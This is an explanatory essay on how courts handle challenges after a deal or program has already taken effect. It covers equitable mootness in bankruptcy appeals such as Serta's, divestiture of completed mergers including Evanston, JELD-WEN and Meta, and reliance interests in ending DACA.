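The first was Judge Cheryl Ann Krause, in the case of One2One, a small billing company. A trial judge had dismissed an appeal by the company's largest creditor, the printing company Quad/Graphics. The Third Circuit reinstated the appeal because the plan was simple enough to undo, and Krause wrote separately to urge her colleagues to reform or abandon the doctrine. Congress gave creditors a right to appeal, she argued, and federal courts must normally decide the cases Congress sends them. The Code expressly protects good-faith buyers and lenders from some of the effects of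 an appeal, which suggests that Congress did not mean to protect everyone else. Bankruptcy judges also lack the life tenure that the Constitution gives other federal judges, so an appeal may be a creditor's first chance to have a judge with that independence rule on a plan.

Krause also thought the doctrine gave companies a reason to rush, because a company that carries out its plan before an appeals court can act gains a defense that has nothing to do with whether the plan was lawful. Courts then spend months or years deciding whether to hear the appeal, which can be harder than deciding the appeal itself.

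Judge Thomas Ambro answered her a few weeks later in the Tribune case. He accepted that it may be unfair to deny relief to a creditor who lost because of a judge's error. But if a reversal sends a company back into bankruptcy, people who did nothing wrong may lose jobs, contracts and savings. He thought courts should dismiss an appeal only when relief would do significant harm, which he said was rare but did happen.

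Ambro is right that an appeals court should sometimes leave a plan alone. If striking a clause worth $5 million to one creditor would close factories, few people would want a judge to strike it. But a judge can weigh that harm when choosing a remedy, after deciding whether the clause is lawful. Ambro's claim about rarity is also hard to test, because some creditors who expect a dismissal will settle for less or never appeal.

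Krause's suggestion that courts look at the merits first has gained support. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit sent back the dismissal of an appeal involving a fish farm, VeroBlue, and told the trial judge to make at least a preliminary review of the merits before considering dismissal. The Second Circuit had done something similar in the 2005 Metromedia case. It found that the bankruptcy judge had not justified the plan's releases, which protected people who were not themselves bankrupt. It left the releases in place because the opponents had not sought a stay, but later creditors could cite the ruling.

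### Serta's bargain with some of its lenders

The dispute in Serta's 2023 bankruptcy began with loans the company took out in 2016. It borrowed $1.95 billion secured by a first claim on its assets and $450 million secured by a second claim, from groups of lenders who could trade their shares of the debt. The first-claim agreement required any payment to go to all lenders in proportion to what they held. Serta could drop that rule only if every affected lender agreed.

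The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C.* (Oldham, 2024) illustrates equal sharing with a company that owes five lenders $30 million each. If the company repays $30 million, each lender gets $6 million. If it fails and can repay only $90 million of the $150 million, each lender gets $18 million. But if three of the five, who hold a majority of the debt, have first agreed with the company to exchange their loans for new ones that rank ahead of the rest, those three recover everything and the other two get nothing.

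Serta made a deal of this kind in 2020, when the pandemic left it short of cash. A group of lenders provided $200 million in new money and exchanged $1.2 billion of old loans for about $875 million of new ones. The new loans ranked ahead of all the old debt, including another $862 million of loans that had once ranked first. To get around the rule on equal sharing, Serta and the group relied on an exception that let the company buy back its debt through an "open market purchase", a term the agreement did not define.

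The excluded lenders had offered Serta an unequal exchange of their own. According to Serta Simmons Bedding, they relied on the same exception, and the company turned them down because their terms were worse. Some sued in New York to block the winning deal but dropped the case after a judge refused a preliminary injunction, then sued again in 2022 for damages. Others sued for breach of contract.

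The favored lenders had anticipated lawsuits and obtained an indemnity, a promise that Serta would cover any losses they suffered because of the deal. The indemnity became the main issue in the appeal against the bankruptcy plan. If the excluded lenders won damages from the favored lenders, Serta would have to pay. One of its directors testified that the bill could approach a billion dollars and would "clearly imperil the company".

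Serta filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2023, with a plan that preserved the indemnity. Other creditors objected because the Code disallows claims for reimbursement that still depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit. The night before the confirmation hearing, Serta replaced the old indemnity with a new one on the same terms, and it revised the wording on the second-to-last day of the hearing. Serta and the favored lenders then agreed that the old indemnity was invalid, but argued that the new one was part of a settlement that had won the lenders' votes. The bankruptcy judge accepted that argument on June 6.

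The opponents asked the bankruptcy court, the district court and the Fifth Circuit for a stay, and all three refused. The plan took effect on June 29, 2023. According to Citadel Equity Fund and AG Centre Street Partnership, the favored lenders could have delayed the closing by withholding their approval of certain documents, but went ahead knowing about the appeal.

### Removing one clause

The Fifth Circuit ruled 18 months later, on December 31, 2024. It held that the 2020 exchange was not an open market purchase and sent the excluded lenders' contract claims back to the bankruptcy court. It also found the indemnity unlawful, both because it was in substance the old indemnity, which the Bankruptcy Code disallowed, and because it treated creditors in the same class unequally. Citadel, for example, had bought some of the 2020 debt later and faced no lawsuits over the exchange, so the indemnity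 was worthless to it.

Serta and the favored lenders asked the court to dismiss the appeals against the plan as equitably moot. There was no stay, and the company had carried out the plan, so two of the three factors favored dismissal. But by then the opponents wanted the court only to strike the indemnity and leave the new shares, new loans and payments in place. The judges struck it because the lenders who would lose the indemnity had taken part in the appeal and removing it would not endanger the reorganization. Its removal relieved Serta of what might have been its largest liability, although the company had argued to keep the clause. *Equitable Mootness Doesn’t Protect Parties to the Appeal*, in Rochelle's Daily Wire, interprets the decision as limiting the doctrine's protection to those who are not parties to the appeal.

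The favored lenders said removing the indemnity was unfair because they would not have voted for the plan without it. The judges replied that parties could say the same about any clause. If an appeals court could not remove a single clause, and could not undo the whole plan without wrecking the company, nobody could get effective review of "even clearly unlawful provisions".

Five of the lenders took their objection to the Supreme Court. Barings' *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that the Fifth Circuit had imposed a plan that no creditor had voted for. The Code normally requires creditors to approve material changes, and courts that strike an essential term from a contract do not usually enforce the rest. The plan also contained a clause making its terms inseparable. According to the bankruptcy judge, the lenders had agreed to exchange nearly a billion dollars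 of secured claims for shares, partly in return for the indemnity. They lost the indemnity but could not recover those claims.

This is a serious objection, and it persuaded the Second Circuit in a similar case. The cable company Charter Communications had built its 2009 plan around a settlement with its controlling investor, Paul Allen. In 2012 the court dismissed an appeal against that settlement as equitably moot. Allen might have withdrawn the benefits he had given the company if he lost what he had received in return, and new negotiations could have endangered Charter's recovery. The court also wrote that if the settlement had been unlawful, it would have been fair to make the parties return their "ill-gotten gains".

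The Fifth Circuit's answer was still the better one for Serta. The favored lenders had invited the dispute by joining a contentious exchange, and they knew that an appeals court might strike the indemnity. If it was essential to them, they could have refused to close until the appeal was over. Barings proposed a new plan and a new vote instead. The courts could in theory have ordered that, but as Serta Simmons Bedding pointed out, none of the courts in the cases the lenders cited had undone a plan after a company had carried it out. If that had been the only remedy available, the indemnity would in practice have survived. Such a rule would also have rewarded anyone who put an unlawful term into a plan, called it essential and closed quickly.

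Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, lenders cannot be sure of keeping every term of a plan, so they may demand more from the next struggling company or refuse to deal with it. Removing one clause would also be much less fair to a small creditor who had given up a claim in return for it and had no say over the closing date.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Barings, LLC v. AG Centre Street Partnership* (2025), the lenders asked whether an appeals court can, without a new vote of creditors, materially alter a plan already carried out. They expressly did not ask the justices to reconsider equitable mootness. On November 10, 2025, the justices declined to hear the case, with Alito not taking part. Their refusal leaves the Fifth Circuit's decision standing but sets no rule for other courts. The favored lenders will themselves have to pay any damages the excluded lenders win over the 2020 exchange.

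### Why a stay is hard to get

A stay would have avoided the argument over what to salvage. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down a plan that would have shielded members of the Sackler family, who owned the maker of OxyContin, from lawsuits over opioids. The courts could send that plan back for renegotiation because it was stayed during the appeal, as Barings' *Application for an Extension of Time Within Which to File a Petition* (2025) points out, and no shares or money had changed hands. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan under which the family would pay more.

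A Justice Department official challenged Purdue's plan in the Supreme Court, and the federal government does not have to post a bond to obtain a stay in a bankruptcy appeal. Private creditors often do, to cover losses the delay may cause other parties. In the Tribune case, the bankruptcy judge offered Aurelius a stay if it posted a $1.5 billion bond. Aurelius did not post it, the company carried out its plan, and the Third Circuit later counted the lack of a stay against Aurelius.

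Minority lenders to Del Monte Foods, the canned food company, appealed when Judge Michael Kaplan confirmed its bankruptcy plan in New Jersey, but they never reached the stage of posting a bond. Kaplan had refused to delay the plan, so they asked the district court for an emergency stay. They argued that without one, the company would carry out the plan, a court would dismiss their appeal as equitably moot, and they would suffer irreparable harm.

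On June 11, 2026, Judge Kirsch of the district court refused to stay the Del Monte confirmation order. He held that the risk of equitable mootness is not irreparable harm by itself, because otherwise courts would have to grant a stay in every appeal of this kind. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *District Court Denies Stay of Del Monte Confirmation Order*, the judge also reasoned that the harm was financial and that the lenders had conceded Del Monte's creditors could be made to pay money back if the appeal succeeded. He doubted that the lenders would win, and hundreds of other creditors were waiting for their money. Jakubowski, a bankruptcy lawyer, advises opponents in the Third Circuit to identify some other harm that money cannot repair.

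That advice is hard for a lender to follow, since nearly everything it stands to lose in a bankruptcy is money. A court may deny a creditor's request for a stay because the creditor can get its money back later, and the appeal may then fail because it is too late to ask people to return the money.

Chief Justice Roberts had the same worry in *Chafin* about courts granting stays automatically, but the father in that case could be denied a stay and still have his appeal heard. A bankruptcy appellant who is denied a stay may not have the appeal heard at all.

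Courts could remove most of the trap by holding both sides to the same facts throughout the case. If a judge refuses a stay because creditors can return the money, an appeals court should not later dismiss the appeal on the ground that they cannot, unless something has changed. A company that opposes a stay could also promise not to claim equitable mootness on appeal.

Some judges have been more willing to find irreparable harm. In 2007, in the bankruptcy of the cable company Adelphia, a federal judge in New York held that the likely loss of a substantial appeal was irreparable harm. She granted creditors a stay on condition that they post a $1.3 billion bond, but they did not post it.

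### Sales that Congress has protected

Congress has written one rule of this kind into the Code. Under section 363(m), if a bankruptcy judge authorizes a sale or lease of property and the buyer or tenant acts in good faith, a reversal on appeal does not affect the validity of the deal unless the opponent obtained a stay. The rule encourages buyers to pay a fair price for a bankrupt company's assets, because a buyer who might have to return a warehouse two years later would offer less for it. It is narrower than equitable mootness because it protects only buyers and tenants, not everyone who relied on a plan. Judges applying it also do not weigh the effects of undoing each deal.

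The Supreme Court considered section 363(m) in *MOAC Mall Holdings v. Transform Holdco* (2023). Sears had gone bankrupt and sold most of its assets to Transform, including the right to decide who would take over its store leases. Transform chose one of its own companies for the Sears store at the Mall of America in Minnesota, where the rent was $10 a year. The landlord, MOAC, objected that the new tenant had not given the assurances the Code requires. The bankruptcy judge approved the transfer. He refused MOAC a stay after Transform assured him that it would not use section 363(m) against the appeal.

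MOAC won its appeal in the district court. Transform then argued that section 363(m) had deprived the court of jurisdiction, and that its own earlier assurance did not matter because parties cannot waive limits on a court's jurisdiction. The district judge reluctantly agreed that precedent required her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that section 363(m) limits what an appeal can achieve against a good-faith buyer but does not take away a court's power to hear the case. A buyer can therefore lose its protection by giving it up or failing to claim it in time.

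Transform had also argued that the case was moot because the bankrupt company no longer held the lease and no court could bring it back. The justices wrote that they disfavored such arguments. MOAC wanted ordinary appellate relief, and the justices left the lower courts to decide whether the law still allowed it. Maier thinks these remarks cast doubt on the future of equitable mootness, but the justices were discussing constitutional mootness. A judge who dismisses a bankruptcy appeal as equitably moot accepts that relief is possible, and *MOAC* did not decide whether the judge may refuse to grant it.

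## Mergers challenged after they closed

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce it, and customers or rivals can also sue. The usual remedy is divestiture, an order to sell off a business or assets so that customers again have a choice of sellers. A court can order divestiture years after a deal has closed, but by then the merged company has usually combined much of the two businesses. It has dismissed one of the two sales teams, moved everyone onto one computer system, dropped overlapping products and replaced two sets of customer contracts with one.

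A court can make a merged company sell buildings, machines and a brand name. But the buyer also needs managers, suppliers and customers, and may have to get some of these from the company it is supposed to compete against. Until the sale, customers pay the merged company's prices.

### Two hospitals north of Chicago

In January 2000, Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, which ran two hospitals in Chicago's northern suburbs, acquired Highland Park Hospital, the nearest one to the north. The FTC did not investigate at the time. Federal agencies had been losing merger cases in court. The FTC responded by studying completed hospital mergers, hoping to show the harm they did, according to Mondaq's *Revised Remedy Orders Separate Contracting, Not Divestiture of Highland Park Hospital*. It filed a complaint against Evanston in February 2004.

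The delay gave the FTC better evidence, because its economists could measure what had happened to prices instead of predicting it. The FTC's main opinion, *In the Matter of Evanston Northwestern Healthcare Corporation* (Majoras, 2007), explains how the merger raised prices. Health insurers negotiate with hospitals over whether to include them in a network. No other hospital stood in the roughly 13 miles between Evanston and Highland Park, so before the merger an insurer could have dropped one and kept the other. After the merger, it had to take all of the company's hospitals or none.

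Evanston's own economist found that the prices four insurers paid for inpatient care rose by an average of 42 percent. Some of that increase might have happened without the merger, so he compared the increases with those at 18 other hospitals and adjusted for differences such as patients' ages and lengths of stay. Prices had still risen 9 or 10 percent more than he would have predicted. The FTC's economist, using state data, put the unexplained increase at 11 to 18 percent.

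Evanston said it had been undercharging for years and discovered this only when it saw Highland Park's prices while preparing the merger. Its chief operating officer testified that he was "embarrassed". The commissioners did not believe this explanation, because the same man had helped negotiate market rates with the largest insurers, and they doubted that he would have let a subordinate give away millions of dollars on the other contracts.

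In October 2005, an FTC administrative judge ordered Evanston to sell Highland Park within 180 days. According to the FTC, the five commissioners agreed unanimously on August 6, 2007, that the merger was illegal, but they canceled the order to sell.

Seven years of integration had made a sale slower, costlier and more likely to fail. Highland Park had started a heart surgery program since the merger, and the FTC's own medical expert was unsure the program would have enough patients to continue without Evanston. If it closed, ambulances would have to take emergency cases elsewhere, and the hospital could lose other heart procedures that need surgeons on standby. After a sale, Highland Park would also have to replace a medical records system that had cost Evanston about $14 million. As with Serta's bankruptcy plan, undoing the deal could hurt people outside it, here the patients.

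The commissioners conceded that Highland Park could have made most of the improvements without merging, so the improvements did not justify the merger. They did, however, help Evanston keep the hospital.

Rosch (2008) tried to limit the precedent in *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy*. He wrote that a company that closes a deal after learning of an investigation does so "at its peril" and cannot use later improvements to avoid a forced sale. Chicago Bridge & Iron, a builder of large storage tanks, had bought a rival's assets after learning of such an investigation, and the FTC ordered it to divest. Justice Gray drew a similar distinction in *Mills v. Green* about a defendant who keeps building after learning of a suit.

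Evanston had received no warning, which is a fair reason to treat it more gently than Chicago Bridge. But the FTC found that its executives had expected the merger to give them more leverage to raise prices.

### Making one company bargain against itself

Instead of ordering a sale, the FTC required Evanston to set up separate negotiating teams, one for Highland Park and one for the other two hospitals. The teams could not share confidential information, and neither could make its contract depend on the other's. Insurers could reopen existing contracts, and the teams would negotiate separately unless an insurer chose to bargain for all three hospitals together.

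Both teams worked for the same owner, so a Highland Park negotiator who undercut Evanston Hospital would be taking business from her own employer. The FTC's staff lawyers raised this problem and pointed out that a similar arrangement had failed in a Justice Department case.

The commissioners responded by providing for binding arbitration. If an insurer and a negotiating team could not agree, the insurer could demand mediation and then arbitration. Each side would submit a final offer, and the arbitrator would pick the one closer to a fair price in a market where the hospitals still competed. An extreme offer would probably lose, and the loser would pay for the arbitration. Rosch called separate negotiations without this provision a "non-starter". The provision gave insurers some protection, but it relied on an arbitrator's estimate of the prices competition would have produced. The order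 was to last 20 years. It did not compensate anyone for the higher prices since 2000, so patients and health plans had to sue separately for that money.

The FTC has not treated the case as a model. ProMedica, a hospital company in Toledo, Ohio, proposed a similar arrangement after it took over St. Luke's Hospital in 2010. The FTC ordered a divestiture instead, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2014. ProMedica had agreed to limits on integration while the FTC investigated, so St. Luke's was still a working hospital when it became independent again in 2016. It joined another hospital company in 2020 and closed in 2023. The merger may not be to blame, since St. Luke's was already losing money before it, but a hospital can be too weak to compete for long even if it was kept intact during the challenge.

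### A door factory changes hands after 12 years

Steves and Sons, a family-owned company in Texas, makes interior doors. It buys doorskins, the molded panels on the front and back of a door, from larger companies that also make doors. Three American companies sold doorskins until 2012. That year one of them, JELD-WEN, bought another, CMI, including a factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania. The Justice Department reviewed the deal and did not challenge it.

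Two years later JELD-WEN gave notice that it would end Steves's supply contract in 2021. Masonite, the only other American seller, refused to sign a supply agreement and offered doorskins only at prices Steves could not sustain, according to JD Supra. Steves sued in June 2016. A jury found that the merger had violated the Clayton Act, and the trial judge ordered JELD-WEN to sell the factory.

Faegre Drinker's *Groundbreaking Fourth Circuit Decision Upholds Private Plaintiff’s Successful Effort* notes that federal agencies had often broken up completed mergers, but no private plaintiff had obtained such an order before Steves. The judge applied much the same test as for any permanent injunction. According to Mintz (2021), he reasoned that money could not remedy the harm to Steves, which testimony indicated would probably go out of business by September 2021 without help. JELD-WEN would suffer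 too, but the judge could reduce that harm by requiring the new owner to sell JELD-WEN as many doorskins as it needed for two years.

The jury had also awarded Steves $36.4 million for past losses and $139.4 million for future lost profits, after the tripling that antitrust law requires, according to BCLP's *A New Wrinkle in Antitrust Litigation*. The judge would not let Steves have both the sale and the future damages, since the sale was meant to prevent those losses.

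In February 2021 the federal appeals court in Virginia upheld the sale and called the case "a poster child for divestiture". It rejected JELD-WEN's argument that Steves had waited too long to sue. MLex's *Steves and Sons case against Jeld-Wen 'poster child for divestiture'* (2021) reports that the court also vacated the award for future profits.

The factory took almost four more years to change hands.

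| Date | Event | Time since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | JELD-WEN buys CMI | |
| June 2016 | Steves sues | Almost 4 years |
| February 2018 | Jury finds the merger illegal | Over 5 years |
| October 2018 | Judge orders the factory's sale | 6 years |
| February 2021 | Appeals court upholds the order | Over 8 years |
| September 2021 | Steves's supply contract due to end | Almost 9 years |
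| December 2024 | JELD-WEN signs a sale agreement with Woodgrain | Over 12 years |
| January 2025 | Sale closes | Over 12 years |

The judge deliberately caused some of the delay. Freshfields' *Fourth Circuit Opens the Door to Divestitures in Private Merger Challenges* explains that he ordered a court-appointed official to auction the factory only if the appeals court agreed. This protected JELD-WEN from losing the factory under an order that might turn out to be wrong, but also let it keep the factory throughout the appeal and the search for a buyer. The sale closed more than three years after the date by which Steves was supposed to need it.

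Woodgrain, a maker of wood products, paid $115 million for the Towanda factory, JELD-WEN (2025) announced. JELD-WEN challenged the sale the next month but dropped the case before a court ruled, according to Woodworking Network's *Woodgrain wins Towanda fight as Jeld-Wen drops challenge ending 10-year battle*. Woodgrain had owned part of the factory before 2012, according to *JELD-WEN Plant Returns to Woodgrain*, and planned to keep all the employees. Woodgrain says the factory still makes doorskins and that it is investing in the site, but these statements do not show whether doorskins have become cheaper or easier to buy.

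JELD-WEN had at least as much reason as Evanston to be surprised, because the government had examined its deal and let it close, but it still lost its Towanda factory. The most likely explanation is that the factory was easier to separate than Highland Park hospital. A new owner could run Towanda and sell the same product to the same kinds of customers, whereas Highland Park's heart surgeons might have depended on Evanston for patients. Steves could also argue that it would probably fail without a sale, while the harm in Evanston was spread across many insurers and their customers.

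### How often divestiture has worked

In *The Antimerger Law*, the economist Kenneth Elzinga (1969) asked whether the government's victories in merger cases it had won or settled were "pyrrhic". He studied 39 cases and counted relief as successful if it re-created an independent competitor that could survive. In his dissertation on the same question, he rated the relief deficient or unsuccessful in about three-fourths of the cases. When he also considered how long the relief had taken, he rated it unsuccessful in more than three-fourths. He blamed the difficulty of rebuilding a company that another had absorbed, deciding which parts to sell and finding a suitable buyer. The government had also often settled for rules about how the merged company could sell its products.

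Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The reviewing agency can extend the wait by requesting more information, and it can use the time to seek an injunction. Smaller deals are exempt, and an agency that lets the waiting period end can still challenge the merger later. Rosch noted that the law was meant to stop illegal mergers beforehand but left intact the FTC's power to order divestiture. According to the FTC's 2007 report on the notice program, the agency later reached a settlement requiring Dairy Farmers of America to give up a stake it had already bought in a dairy, which protected competition for milk sales in 100 school districts.

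The FTC later found much better results in its own research. Its staff published a follow-up in 2017 to a 1999 study, covering all 89 orders that settled the agency's objections to mergers proposed from 2006 to 2012 (Paul Weiss, 2017). They interviewed buyers, competitors and customers for 50 orders, sent questionnaires to buyers for another 15, and relied mainly on internal and public information for 24 pharmaceutical orders. They counted an order as successful if it maintained or restored the level of competition that existed before the merger. Of the 50 orders studied through interviews, 83 percent succeeded. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) describes the same result as a failure rate of close to 20 percent.

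The contrast with Elzinga suggests, but does not prove, that advance notice helped. Elzinga was an outsider looking for an independent new competitor, while the FTC was evaluating its own work and asking a somewhat different question. The FTC had also learned to choose better buyers and asset packages.

Most of the orders in the 2017 study settled cases before the companies had combined, so its 83 percent figure is probably too optimistic for mergers that closed years ago. The study's findings on what to sell are more useful for those mergers. The FTC (2017) reported that sales of ongoing businesses were "particularly successful", while sales of selected assets did less well. After several years of integration, a company may have only selected assets left to sell.

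### Closing the deal does not end the case

In February 2007 Whole Foods agreed to buy Wild Oats, a smaller chain of natural and organic supermarkets, for about $565 million. The FTC asked a federal court in Washington for a preliminary injunction to delay the deal until it could try the case. The judge refused on August 16, an appeals court refused an emergency order a week later, and the companies closed the deal on August 28. Whole Foods then sold 35 stores to another company and began closing others.

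Whole Foods argued that the case was moot because there was no longer a merger to stop. The appeals court rejected that argument when it ruled on the FTC's appeal in *FTC v. Whole Foods Market* in July 2008. Under the effectual-relief test, the case was not moot just because Wild Oats could not be restored exactly as it had been. A judge could still stop further integration, order Whole Foods to run the remaining Wild Oats stores separately, or make it sell some of them. The court thought that a merger could nearly always be reversed at least in part.

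The court then found that the trial judge had underestimated the FTC's case. He had concentrated on shoppers who would switch to ordinary supermarkets and given too little weight to committed customers who would not. The ruling required him to reconsider whether to grant an injunction, but did not find the merger illegal.

A hold-separate order is the merger equivalent of a stay. It lets the buyer own the business but requires the buyer to keep it separate and preserve the staff, brand and records that a future buyer would need. The order is most useful on the day the deal closes, but by the time the FTC won its appeal, Whole Foods had owned Wild Oats for 11 months.

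The parties settled in March 2009. Whole Foods agreed to put the Wild Oats name and 32 stores up for sale, 19 of which it had already closed. Wild Oats never returned as a national supermarket chain, although Walmart began selling groceries under the name in 2014. Winning on mootness let the FTC continue its case and gave it leverage in settlement talks, but the competitor it had sued to protect was largely gone.

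### Instagram, WhatsApp and the passage of time

Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals in advance and did not try to block either. It sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly and should have to sell them. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls this "regulator's remorse" and claims that the FTC had approved the Instagram purchase. But under the 1976 law, a decision not to sue is not an approval. The age of a purchase does not by itself bar a challenge either. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares it had bought about 40 years earlier.

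Judge James Boasberg, who also presided over the removal flights case, heard six weeks of evidence in 2025 and ruled for Meta on November 18. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains why timing decided the case. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court to stop someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg read this to cover only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will". The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly at the time of trial, and a past monopoly was not enough.

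The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. By 2025 that was only a small part of what people did on Meta's apps, and they spent most of their time there watching videos from strangers, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. Judge Boasberg counted those two services as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included them. He did not have to decide what the market would have looked like if Instagram and WhatsApp had stayed independent.

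The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. It maintains that Meta's market power was clear in 2020 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In its May brief, it argued that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026).

The FTC's position makes practical sense. More than four years passed between the complaint and the trial, long enough for technology markets to change completely. If only market conditions at trial count, a defendant gains from every postponement, and a company that held an illegal monopoly for years may never have to give up what it bought to protect that monopoly. But the wording of section 13(b) favors Boasberg. An injunction is also meant to improve future conditions, and breaking up a company that faces strong competition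 might not help customers.

The FTC might have avoided the argument over tense by starting in its own administrative court, as it did with Evanston. The section of the Clayton Act that governs those cases covers anyone who "is violating or has violated" the Act's merger rules. The FTC would still have had to prove that the purchases violated the Act and show that a sale would restore competition.

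Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the appeal, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado*. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) also supports it. The appeals court had not scheduled argument when they filed, and Meta's supporters were still filing briefs in late August 2026. If the FTC wins on timing, the case would probably return to Boasberg to decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2020. He would have to find that it did before considering how to separate two apps that Meta has owned for more than a decade.

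## DACA and reliance on government action found unlawful

The burden of ending an unlawful government program falls mainly on the people who enrolled in it, whereas most of the burden of a court-ordered sale of Instagram would fall on Meta, the company that bought it. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) lets some undocumented immigrants who came to the United States as children live and work there for two years at a time. Federal courts have ruled against it four times since 2021, yet it still covered more than 436,000 people in June 2026.

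### What people built on a three-page memo

Congress had considered the DREAM Act, a bill to give these immigrants a path to citizenship, but never passed it. In June 2012 Janet Napolitano, President Obama's secretary of homeland security, created DACA with a three-page memo to immigration officials. It covered people under 31 who had arrived before they turned 16, had lived in the country since 2007, were students, high school graduates or veterans, and had no serious criminal record.

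Officials could give an applicant a renewable promise not to deport him for two years, which lawyers call forbearance. Under regulations much older than DACA, a person with such a promise can also apply for a work permit and qualify for Social Security and Medicare. Napolitano wrote that her memo gave nobody a substantive right.

About 700,000 people enrolled anyway. They earned degrees, started businesses, bought homes and had some 200,000 children who are American citizens, according to arguments their supporters later made in the Supreme Court. Employers trained them and states taxed them. New Jersey says it collects $18.7 million a year from them in income tax, while Texas says it spends more than $750 million a year on their emergency medical care, schooling and social services. Judge Smith (2025) recounts both claims, which the states made in support of their own sides, in *State of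 Texas v. United States of America*, the latest appeals court opinion on the program.

The number of active DACA recipients fell from 533,280 at the end of 2024 to 495,320 a year later, according to La Opinión's *DACA se debilita* (2026). By June 30, 2026, it had fallen to 436,350, with more than 125,000 renewals pending, according to CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs*. The median renewal took about 15 days in the 2025 fiscal year. Infobae's *Las renovaciones de DACA tardan hasta siete meses* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the government estimated about seven months. The government advises people to apply four to five months before their protection expires, so those who do can still lose protection for weeks.

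Javier Diego Jacinto lost his job as an assistant principal in Los Angeles when his work permit expired in March 2026. Pierre-Bravo (2026) reported in *DACA recipients are losing protections and work permits as renewal delays surge* that a medical school graduate who applied in December 2025 was still waiting for his permit in May and could not start his hospital training without it. People whose permits lapse cannot collect unemployment benefits and may also lose their health insurance.

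### A duty to weigh reliance

In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful. The next day the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it. People whose protection would expire within six months could renew once more, and everyone else's protection would run out.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (Roberts, 2020), the Supreme Court voted five to four to set aside the decision to end DACA. All parties agreed that the government could end the program. The dispute was about the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to give a reasoned explanation for its actions.

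Chief Justice Roberts found two gaps in Duke's explanation. Sessions's legal opinion bound her, but it concerned benefits such as work permits. She could have ended those and kept the promise not to deport people, and she gave no reason for ending both. She had also ignored people's reliance on DACA. The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Explains How to End Biden's Immigration Programs* quotes Roberts's statement that the department was "not writing on a blank slate." The department had to consider whether people had relied on DACA, how significant their interests were, and whether other concerns outweighed them.

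This duty is procedural, so an agency can satisfy it and still end the program. Roberts accepted that the department might find reliance unjustified because of the warnings in Napolitano's memo, or give it little weight because the benefits were unlawful. It might instead choose a slower ending that let people finish a degree or a course of medical treatment, but the department had to choose among these options itself.

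Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, had written in 2018 that the reliance interests did not outweigh the doubts about DACA's legality. The majority disregarded her reasoning because she was defending Duke's decision instead of making a new one, and an agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who would have considered Nielsen's memo, thought the ruling would only cause some delay, but the delay was enough to save DACA. Acting Secretary Chad Wolf cut the program back in July 2020 while he reconsidered it. A judge ruled that November that Wolf did not hold his office lawfully, and in January 2021 President Biden ordered the department to preserve DACA.

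Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, argued in dissent that DACA was "unlawful from its inception" (quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission*). In his view, reliance is irrelevant when an agency never had the power to act. Otherwise, one administration could create an unlawful program by memo, and the next would have to justify its policy to a court before ending the program.

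Thomas was right that ending DACA took more explanation than starting it, which Napolitano had done without asking for public comment. But in 2020 the Supreme Court had not decided whether DACA was lawful. If an attorney general's opinion were enough to make reliance irrelevant, any new administration could avoid the duty to consider it by declaring its predecessor's policies illegal. Even when a program is unlawful, officials have to decide how quickly to end it, and the effect on people who planned around it is relevant to that decision.

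Judges still apply the rule. On November 17, 2026, Judge Julia Kobick in Massachusetts suspended new restrictions on internships for foreign students, partly because the government had ignored reliance on a policy dating from 1991, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). But the rule helps only when a court can review the decision. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that judges cannot review the government's decision to end temporary protected status for Haitians and Syrians, according to Law360's *Justices Let Trump End Temporary Status For Haiti, Syria*. Some of the Haitians had held that status since 2010.

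### Two programs with the same legal defect

In November 2014 the Obama administration announced a similar program, DAPA, for up to 4.3 million parents of American citizens and permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued before it began. A federal judge in Texas, Andrew Hanen, blocked it in February 2015, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court split evenly, which left it blocked. The program had never taken effect, as the government noted when it abandoned DAPA in 2017, so nobody had a permit to lose.

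Texas did not challenge the original DACA program until May 2018, almost six years after it began. Hanen thought it was probably unlawful too, but he refused a preliminary injunction because the states had waited too long and, as he wrote, "the egg has been scrambled."

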